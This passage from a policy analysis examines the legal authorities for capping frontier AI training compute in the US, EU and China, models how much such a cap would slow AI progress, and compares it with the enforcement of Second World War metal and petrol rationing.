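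The Act lapsed for some weeks in the autumn of 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone advised that agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts until Congress renewed it, though they could arguably place orders under existing ones. By the same reasoning, a president could not issue a new cap during a lapse, and companies would dispute whether an existing cap still bound them.

Congress may also narrow the power when it renews it. The bipartisan *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow controls on the general distribution of a civilian material only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The controls could last one year, plus up to 180 days if the president told Congress the extension was essential. The bill would also delete "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate",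 which would make any order harder to justify. Its lead sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, offered the same limits in June as an amendment to the defence bill. If they became law, a cap on chip sales under the Defense Production Act could last at most about 18 months.

A few parts of the Act never expire. One of them, § 4558, lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies that help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Laboratories that wanted to slow down together could use such an agreement if the president were willing to sponsor it, but it would bind only those that signed.

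### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over supplying AI is the best recent evidence of how officials read the Act. Anthropic's contract did not allow the military to use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act unless Anthropic agreed by that Friday to remove those restrictions.

Rozenshtein argues that the government's case would depend on whether it was demanding an existing product or a new one. The same model under different contract terms looks like an existing product, and the allocation power's reference to "conditions" helps the government's case. A version of Claude retrained to remove its safety training looks more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly let the government demand. The regulations also let companies, by default, reject priority orders for items they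 do not supply.

A cap would avoid this difficulty because it would not require anyone to make anything. The dispute also makes it harder for developers to argue that the Act has nothing to do with AI. President Biden had already used Title VII, which covers information-gathering, to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. His order has since been rescinded, but administrations of both parties have now treated AI developers as subject to the Act.

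After the deadline, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of ordering it to supply the model, so Hegseth's threat did not lead to a court test of the Act. Rozenshtein suggests that a credible threat might have been enough, since legal uncertainty also puts pressure on a company. A president could use the same uncertainty to obtain a "voluntary" slowdown. But a company fighting a formal order could comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. Even a brief suspension would seriously weaken a cap meant to last only a few months.

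### Emergency economic powers after the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. It lets the president regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

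The International Emergency Economic Powers Act can support a compute threshold when the target is foreign. Treasury rules issued under the act, which took effect in January 2025, barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rules did not limit what an American company could train.

President Trump read IEEPA much more broadly in 2025, using it to impose tariffs that included a 10 percent baseline on imports from all trading partners. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. In the passage reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Tariffs*, Chief Justice Roberts began with Congress's constitutional power to tax and treated tariffs as an exercise of that power.

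The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which appear in a long list of verbs and nouns. Roberts dismissed this as an argument from "two words separated by 16 others" (quoted in the Washington Legal Foundation's *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Strikes Down Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). The words could not support a power to tax any product from any country at any rate.

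That holding does not rule out a cap, because a cap is not a tax. The statute also lists "prohibit" and "use", so a president would have a much stronger textual argument for stopping a foreign-owned company from training on its chips in the United States than Trump had for tariffs.

The president would have more difficulty controlling the property of American companies. OpenAI has large foreign investors, including Japan's SoftBank, and the government could argue that these investors have an interest in its chips. But that argument would let the president control the equipment of nearly every large listed company in the country, because nearly all have foreign shareholders. The ruling makes it hard to read such broad power into a few general words. The government would also have to show that the threat came largely from abroad, but a cap would be meant to restrain models built at home.

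### Why export law stops at the border

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department firm authority over chips, but only when the chips or related technology go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The department can require licenses for exports from the United States, shipments from one foreign country to another, and changes of user or purpose within a foreign country. If a company in Texas buys chips from Nvidia in California and trains a model in Texas, no export takes place.

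Export controls can reach some activity inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's country. The department could therefore require licences for some foreign researchers to work on a controlled model. This might slow a laboratory down, but it would not limit how much compute the laboratory used.

Export law would be more useful for American companies' data centres abroad. The department can attach conditions to a licence, so it could, for example, allow chip exports to the Gulf states only if nobody used the chips for training runs above a given size. Together with a domestic law, this would stop companies from avoiding a cap by moving their training overseas.

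### Constitutional challenges

If a president imposed a cap under an existing statute, companies would probably first challenge it under the major questions doctrine, by which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they let the executive decide a matter of vast economic and political importance. Halting frontier training would surely qualify. The government could answer that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct the economy. Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorised some compulsion, but thinks an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products.

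The vote in the tariff case suggests that companies would be more likely to win this argument. Although the result was 6–3, only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of the opinion that relied on the doctrine. The three liberal justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* lists Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito as dissenters. They objected partly because they would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs. A cap on training in Texas is mainly a domestic matter, so as many as six justices might apply the doctrine to it.

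A company could also claim compensation. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and a rule that restricts the use of property without seizing it can still count as a taking if it goes too far. To decide whether it does, courts consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

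The precedents on compensation favour the government. Owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 sued for compensation, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines and owners may have to bear temporary wartime restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation.

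A takings claim against a limit on training would also be weakened by companies' freedom to keep using their chips to serve customers. The claim would be stronger against a freeze on new data centres, since a half-built site may have no other use, and against a cap that lasted for most of a chip's short working life. Even then, a successful claim would usually require the government to pay compensation but leave the cap in place. Companies that broke contracts to obey the Defense Production Act would also have some protection from liability under § 4557.

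Due process is a smaller problem if the cap is a number. The Constitution requires fair notice of what the law prohibits, and a developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP. Companies could much more easily challenge the "superintelligence precursor characteristic" in the Sanders and Casar bill, since they might not know whether a model had one until they had trained it. An order aimed at one company would also require giving that company an opportunity to respond, which a general rule for all developers normally would not.

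The outcome of a free speech challenge is the hardest to predict. If choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, as some scholars argue, a limit on training restricts expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected, though several justices doubted how far the principle extends. Companies could also cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, because developers arguably need compute to produce a language model as publishers need paper and ink to produce a newspaper.

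The government would answer a First Amendment challenge by arguing that a FLOP limit applies regardless of what a model is trained to say. Courts judge such content-neutral rules more leniently, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld, on national security grounds, a law that threatened to shut down a platform with about 170 million American users. A compute cap would probably survive on the same reasoning. The Scher agreement's restrictions on research would be more likely to be struck down, because they depend on the subject a scientist is studying.

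### What Congress would have to do

A new statute would remove the major questions objection and most of the doubts about the president's authority. Congress can regulate interstate commerce, and training commercial models that serve customers across the country falls well within that power. The compensation and free speech claims would remain, but neither looks strong enough to defeat a short, content-neutral cap.

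Of the pending bills, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would authorise limits on training itself. The data-centre moratorium would cover only new capacity, and Senator Hawley's bill would cover only testing.

People disagree about how long legislation would take. The critical reader of the AI Futures Project's plan estimated four to six years from the start of the process to an enforceable rule, and noted that even the Sarbanes–Oxley Act took about eight months after the collapse of Enron. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks. If Congress wrote the limit into the statute, the prohibition could apply as soon as the president signed it, but a law that told an agency to choose the number would need a rulemaking first. Since Congress has to renew the Defense Production Act anyway, the quickest route might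 be to add a sentence stating that the act's allocation power covers limits on AI training.

### The European Union

The EU has clearer powers over AI models than the United States, but they apply to sale, not training. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act does not apply, however, to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8)). The Commission can also change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but this would only change which developers have extra duties. A company could therefore train a model of any size in Europe, but would risk losing its European customers when it tried to release the model.

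The European Chips Act of 2023 contains a power similar to the priorities power in American law. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, can declare a crisis if a serious semiconductor shortage threatens critical sectors such as health care or energy. The Commission may then require certain chip factories in the EU to fill orders for crisis-relevant products first. These powers are meant to increase supply to important users, and they do not let the Commission cap production or forbid a company to use chips it has bought.

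European governments that want an actual cap would do better to use Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It allows the Council, on a proposal from the Commission and without a vote in the European Parliament, to adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", especially when supplies of a product run short. In 2022 the Council used it to set a target for cutting gas consumption, which the Council could later make binding. But gas was scarce then, and a government that wanted to limit training because AI was dangerous would have to defend the limit as an economic measure before the EU's Court of Justice. An ordinary EU law would take longer to adopt but would be safer from legal challenge.

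### China

China's rules for generative AI have the same gap as the EU's. The Interim Measures of 2023 regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies that develop models without offering them to the public. No published Chinese law limits the compute used in a training run.

China's government could impose a cap much more easily, though. Its cabinet, the State Council, can issue administrative regulations without a vote of the legislature. Article 59 of the 2015 National Security Law provides for security reviews of key technologies, information technology products and other matters that may affect national security, and a large training run could easily qualify. Companies would have little chance of stopping a cap in court, because Article 13 of the Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits directly against regulations and other generally binding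 orders.

Officials may not need a formal rule to impose a cap. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. A similar instruction could cap training within days, although foreign governments might have no published text to check it against.

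## How much would a cap slow AI progress?

Even a cap that took effect immediately would slow AI progress only to the extent that progress depends on the compute it limits, and researchers disagree about how much it does. A rough calculation suggests that freezing compute at its current level for a year would delay progress by about seven to nine months, and by less if AI systems take over more of the research.

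### Stopping runs and stopping deliveries

A limit on training runs or research compute constrains a company immediately. A halt to chip deliveries only stops the company's compute from growing, so its effect depends on how fast that compute would otherwise have grown.

OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, equivalent to doubling every six months. At that rate, a company that received no new chips would have half its trend level of compute after six months and a quarter after a year. The gap opens gradually, so over the whole year the company could still do about 46 percent of the computing it would have done with normal deliveries.

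If the government stopped chip production instead of deliveries, chips already in the pipeline would keep arriving for about six months. The company would be at half its trend level at the end of the year and at a quarter of it six months later.

Companies could also make up part of the shortfall by moving chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025. Moving half of that to research would raise its research compute by 50 percent, enough to replace about three and a half months of missing growth.

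### A forecast that ties progress to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most explicit estimate of how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially.

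Their model has two equations. In the first, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A):

horizon = F(A × C)

In the second, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on how much compute goes into experiments (E):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ describes how strongly extra experiments speed up discovery. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, the horizon's growth rate is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute, so halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the horizon's growth rate.

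As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Increasing training compute tenfold fairly consistently multiplied the horizon by a little under three, though the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers do not consider two families decisive evidence.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the period of slower growth.

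These delays result from a permanent slowdown. If growth returned to its old rate after a temporary cap ended, the delay could not be much longer than the cap.

The same equations give a rough figure for a one-year freeze. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. So effective compute normally grows about 17.5-fold a year.

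| What stops growing for a year | Growth in effective compute | Ordinary progress still made |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5-fold | 12 months |
| The largest training runs | 3.5-fold | about 5 months |
| All research compute | about 2.3-fold | about 3½ months |

The last row assumes that β equals 1, which means a fixed amount of experimental compute raises efficiency by the same absolute amount each month. Halving β changes the result only to about four months, and doubling it only to about two and a half. In a second year, a freeze on the size of runs would again allow about five months of progress, but a freeze on all research compute would allow less than two months.

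The estimate of algorithmic progress is the least certain input. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. If the true rate is near the top of that range, freezing the size of training runs would slow AI progress much less.

The model also leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add human staff, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Adding AI systems that do research would matter far more, but Whitfill and colleagues say their model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms produce better AI researchers, and progress accelerates without more chips.

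In their version with staff, effective research labour would need to grow about sevenfold a year to sustain the current rate of algorithmic progress with compute frozen. Companies could not hire people that fast, but they might run enough copies of an AI model to make up the difference. Those copies also need chips, so a limit on research compute would restrict their number if it counted the inference a company runs for its own research, but a limit on the size of training runs would not.

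The model's proportionality may already have broken down. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months instead of seven. Epoch AI's average for training compute growth was still fivefold a year in November 2026, so a matching rise in compute growth doesn't seem to explain the change. The 2029 baseline is therefore probably too late, and the four-year delay is better read as an illustration of the mechanism than as a forecast.

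### How a fixed limit loses force

Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would fit within a cap of 10^26 FLOP after a tenfold reduction, which would take about 25 months at the low rate and 7 months at the high rate.

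Several estimates are near the bottom of Barnett's range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of the three is from *The Price of Progress*, in which Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Part of that drop reflects cheaper hardware and competition. The price is also for running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

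The NanoGPT speedrun shows the process more directly. In this public contest, volunteers race to train a small language model to a set level of performance on standardised hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. No proposed cap would restrict runs this small. Some of the tricks may not work at frontier scale, but researchers under a cap could test thousands of ideas this way and save their permitted large runs for the best ones.

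If efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to lower a limit of 10^26 FLOP to about 6 × 10^25 after six months to keep it equally strict. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the regulator would have to lower it to about 1.3 × 10^25. A six-month cap could work without adjustment at the first rate, but at the second it would lose most of its effect before it ended.

A very low initial limit would delay progress for longer. The Scher agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a five-hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, developers would need about five years to match Grok 4 under that limit. If they improved 60-fold a year, it would take about a year and a half. Like Scher and colleagues, Barnett would therefore also restrict research if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett considers algorithmic progress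 almost impossible to reverse. If algorithms improved until a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working altogether.

The erosion already seems to be far along. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports. The two proposed caps of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of those models. Extrapolating fivefold growth from Grok 4 may therefore overstate how much compute a leading model needs.

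McCandlish attributes many recent gains to algorithms but still calls compute an important foundation. Anthropic now recommends applying regulation at 10^25 FLOP and above. It also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a hard compute limit at any level would constrain Anthropic less than it would constrain them.

### Gains outside the largest training run

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. One way to see how much this adds is to compare models with similar pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before and does not reflect later changes to the model.

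The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The models still became much more capable. Most of the gains came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This taught models to reason through problems at length before answering.

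IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A cap that barred models from going below a loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

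Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), scores on the capabilities index rose 6.9 points a year at a constant loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The 95 percent interval for the share of that speed that would remain is 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over neatly, since companies under a cap would put far more effort into post-training.

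A compute cap that counted only pre-training would also leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, treats the omission of reinforcement learning as a drawback of any limit based on loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's worries: that companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

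Counting every stage of training toward the cap would close part of this gap. Reinforcement learning used little compute at first, but companies have scaled it up quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that in early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and others expected to reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within one to two years if they kept scaling reinforcement learning at that rate. Once reinforcement learning uses a large share of training compute, a limit on total FLOP restricts it too.

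A cap on training would still allow inference scaling, in which developers get better results from a finished model by letting it work on a problem for longer or running many copies at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time that developers adopted this method and heavier reinforcement learning. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference may need large clusters, which governments would already be monitoring. But a cap on training alone would not stop those clusters from running inference, and a rule requiring companies to serve more customers would increase the supply of inference.

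Distributed training matters mainly for limits on unmonitored hardware. The Scher agreement would leave 16-chip clusters unmonitored. One such cluster would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but twenty linked together could do it in three months if the links didn't slow training. In practice the links would slow it somewhat, though better methods reduce the delay. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their maximum size, though a lower maximum would greatly increase the number of sites to inspect. Distributed training is less useful to an established company with a few huge data centres, which could hardly hide a run by spreading it out.

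### The acceleration of 2026

Pre-training began to improve much faster in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

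The implications for a cap depend on what caused the steep line. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investment in research and compute, and says automation played a smaller part. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research with compute it already had. On that account, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and may not last. It would also be a small example of compute overhang, the capacity that can build up while a company is unable to use it.

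If larger training runs produced much of the improvement, a cap on their size in early 2026 would have prevented much of it. The cap would not have stopped gains from better algorithms. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs without knowing how much compute each model used, which OpenAI has not published.

Some critics doubt the curve itself. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects it is a measurement artefact. One concern is that recent models train on more code, which would inflate their results on a test made of code. Ivanov's results weaken that concern somewhat, because using web text instead of code barely changed the main result among the open models.

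Pachocki thinks AI could produce a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics. If that happens, a fixed cap would weaken at a rate closer to the fast end of Barnett's range. So a government planning a cap for 2027 should not assume that efficiency will only triple each year.

### Is compute still the bottleneck?

The best evidence that compute is not the bottleneck is that the pace of improvement at Anthropic recently doubled. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the doubling, and it saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

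The size of the acceleration is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

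More importantly, METR's finding about training compute concerns the change in how fast Anthropic improved. Anthropic's compute kept growing during the period, so the finding doesn't show how fast the company would have improved if that growth had stopped. Training compute is also only part of the compute that research uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's tentative 80 percent to less than half.

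Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If labour stays the same, halving research compute slows progress to 73 percent of its previous pace, and cutting compute to a tenth slows it to 35 percent. Effective labour would have to rise about 6.6-fold to offset the tenfold cut.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Under Tadepalli's formula, a 12-fold increase in labour alone would make software progress nearly four times as fast, but METR measured only about a doubling in speed. The comparison is loose, since the newest models arrived late in the period METR measured and earlier ones had already helped. Still, either the employees overestimate their gains or something else, very possibly limited compute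 for experiments, is holding back progress.

I would expect both explanations to be partly right.

 

On this evidence, a cap on research compute would still slow progress substantially, because testing ideas takes compute no matter who comes up with them. A cap on the size of single training runs looks weaker than it did in 2023, since leading models now need smaller runs and improve more between runs.

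### What a cap would cost companies

A training cap would leave developers paying for chips they could no longer use as planned. At the rental prices used earlier, 100,000 idle chips would cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion a year. Developers have committed to spending far more than that. Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projections from an article in The Information headlined "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem".

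Few of the chips would need to stand idle, though, because companies could use them to serve existing models, as the AI Futures Project points out. If OpenAI had to raise the share of its compute serving customers from about 50 to 70 percent, it would have 40 percent more capacity to sell. Every large developer would be doing the same, so prices would probably fall, and companies that had borrowed against expected revenue from better models would be in the most trouble.

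A cap on chip supply would shift the losses to different companies. Chipmakers would lose sales, and data-centre builders could be left with finished buildings, power contracts and loans but no chips to install. Developers and cloud companies that already own chips would benefit, because those chips would become scarcer and more valuable. Legally protecting companies that break contracts to obey an order would not remove the losses. If a developer were excused from taking a delivery, its supplier would be left with the unsold chips.

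There is little direct evidence of how much a mandatory delay would hurt an AI company, because companies have so far chosen their own delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Its shares still rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and plan its contracts around the delay, whereas a legal cap could take effect in the middle of a contract and last much longer.

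## How well were past emergency supply controls enforced?

Companies that stand to lose this much from a cap would have good reason to evade it, and governments have faced the same problem in earlier emergencies. The United States rationed metals, petrol and meat during the Second World War, Texas limited its oil wells in the 1930s, Brazil rationed electricity in 2001, and Japan did so in 2011. People complied best in Brazil and Japan, where utilities already metered every customer, and worst in Texas, where a producer who obeyed the limit lost oil to neighbours who broke it. A cap on AI training, like Japan's rationing, would cover a few large, visible users, but the rewards for cheating would be closer to those in Texas.

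### Steel, copper and aluminium

The American government first tried to steer scarce metal to war factories with priority ratings. From the summer of 1940, officials rated orders A, B or C, with ten grades within each letter, and suppliers had to fill higher-rated orders first. A contractor with an A rating could pass it to the suppliers of any material it thought it needed.

A priority rating moved an order up the queue but did not limit its size. According to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), the top ratings multiplied because officials could escape blame for late deliveries by giving every contract the highest rating, and contractors had much the same reason to pass that rating on to every subcontractor. When too many orders carried the A-1 rating, the government split it into ten ratings, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones such as AAA. Officials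 called this "priorities inflation".

The ratings system broke down in the first half of 1942, when the military and other buying agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in any previous year. Every three months the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge of war industry, divided the expected supply of each metal among the main programmes. But according to *Defensive War*, part of the official history of the wartime agencies, the officials who issued ratings exceeded those shares, and the ratings never expired. Their holders could claim more metal than existed, so a rating became little more than a "hunting license". In June, manufacturers sent in as many as 130,000 applications a week.

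The Board then tried to set each plant's ration itself. From the third quarter of 1942, metalworking firms had to report their orders, their stocks and the metal they needed, and the Board told each one how much it could buy. The official history gives two figures for how many were covered, some 30,000 plants in *Defensive War* and about 10,000 larger contractors in *Full Tide of War*. The reports showed large excess stocks. In some shipyards, officials found steel that the builders could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort vessels. But opponents of the scheme warned that a factory making a vital part might have to close because the Board had lost its form.

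No method of sharing out metal could have worked while the government was ordering far more than industry could make. The Army's supply programme for 1942 was $62 billion in February, and the Army had to cut it to $31 billion by November, roughly what industry delivered.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in July 1943, was simpler. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, and the Board no longer dealt with most plants directly. Government bodies called claimants estimated how much of each metal their programmes needed. There were seven claimants at first, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) listed fourteen in August 1943. The Board compared their requests with the expected supply and gave each claimant a quarterly allotment. The claimants divided their allotments among their main contractors, who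 passed shares on to subcontractors. Each share carried an allotment number, which worked as a ration ticket at the metal mills, and the mills reported their shipments to the Board.

The Board could therefore check the totals at both ends of the chain without understanding every factory in between. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call the plan a retreat from detailed control, though historians have usually praised it as a triumph of central planning. Gropman, in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, judges that the plan solved the problem of controlling what factories built and when, but took many thousands of people's time. The Board's staff had already tripled to 18,000 in the first half of 1942.

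The claimants exaggerated their needs, as the contractors had before them. For the last quarter of 1943 they requested 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, against an expected supply of 15.4 million. The Board allotted them 16.7 million, and they passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors. The office that distributed aluminium to aircraft makers went further and for a time kept what one history calls a "double set of books". Its stated requirements came into line with actual production only after two quarters. One of about a dozen claimants therefore misled the Board for six months, even though all of them were government bodies on the same side in a war.

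Violators risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine on each count, which is very roughly $190,000 in today's money. The War Production Board could also cut off their supplies. *War Production Board Compliance Procedure* (Blount 1943) describes how this worked in the Denver region, where Blount was the Board's attorney. An investigator examined the company's records, and a part-time commissioner, the dean of a local law school, heard the case informally. The Board could then issue a suspension order, which usually barred the company from dealing in scarce materials for at least three months. In an emergency, the Board could suspend the company first and hold the hearing afterwards.

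The threat of suspension was strong enough for the government to use it for other purposes. In December 1944, officials wanted to limit how many workers less essential businesses could employ, but the manpower agency had no legal power to enforce such limits. The War Production Board therefore announced that it could withdraw materials from businesses that refused to comply, according to its own *War Production in 1944*.

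The Board used its powers selectively. Blount reports that officials closed about 80 percent of cases after the investigation, with at most a warning. In some of these they found no violation or only a trivial one, but they also closed cases when punishing the company would seriously impede the war effort. Companies could also ask for exemptions. In 1944 the Board's industry divisions received 142,068 appeals and granted or recommended relief in almost half of them, although one order on telephones accounted for 64,655 of the total.

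It is hard to say how well the plan would have worked in a severe shortage, because the worst shortages had eased by the time it began, and few companies will break the law to get metal they can buy legally. Copper production peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel the following March, and production then fell because customers ordered less. Some allotment numbers went unused at every stage, which suggests they weren't worth much.

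The plan lasted until the war ended in 1945. The Board's successor phased out the remaining controls gradually. Its *Products Priorities* (1945) still listed limitation and suspension orders that December, when the agency was preparing to close its field offices.

### Petrol and meat

Rationing consumer goods was a much bigger job, because it meant regulating more than 130 million people. Petrol rationing began in seventeen Eastern states on 15 May 1942. German submarines had sunk so many tankers that daily deliveries to the East Coast had fallen by 80 percent, according to American Heritage's *Sorry No Gas*. The government extended rationing to the whole country later that year, even though oil was plentiful in the South-west. It did so mainly to save tyres, since Japan had captured most of the world's rubber plantations, according to the National Park Service's *Rationing of Non-Food Items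 on the World War II Home Front*. Meat rationing followed in spring 1943.

The Office of Price Administration (OPA) issued coupons to every household, and buyers had to hand them over along with their money. A filling station needed the coupons to get more petrol from its supplier, so in principle it collected coupons for every gallon it sold. But officials counted the coupons, not the petrol, so stolen coupons and forgeries that fooled the attendant worked as well as legitimate ones.

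Illicit gasoline ration coupons circulated widely in the United States during World War II. Investigators found four men in New York with a press ready to print 5 million counterfeit coupons, enough for 25 million gallons. In 1944 the Office of Price Administration began to put serial numbers on the coupons for drivers with extra allowances and asked motorists to sign theirs, so that investigators could trace suspect coupons to their source.

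The US Office of Price Administration estimated that fake coupons accounted for 5 percent of petrol sales, and another study put illegal purchases at 8 percent, according to Indiana University's *Black Markets during World War II*. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, because people could also buy petrol illegally without a coupon. But the economic historian Hugh Rockoff warns that black markets leave poor records and that any figure has a wide margin of error. If these estimates are roughly right, more than nine-tenths of petrol sales were legal, which seems a good result for a system that relied on paper coupons.

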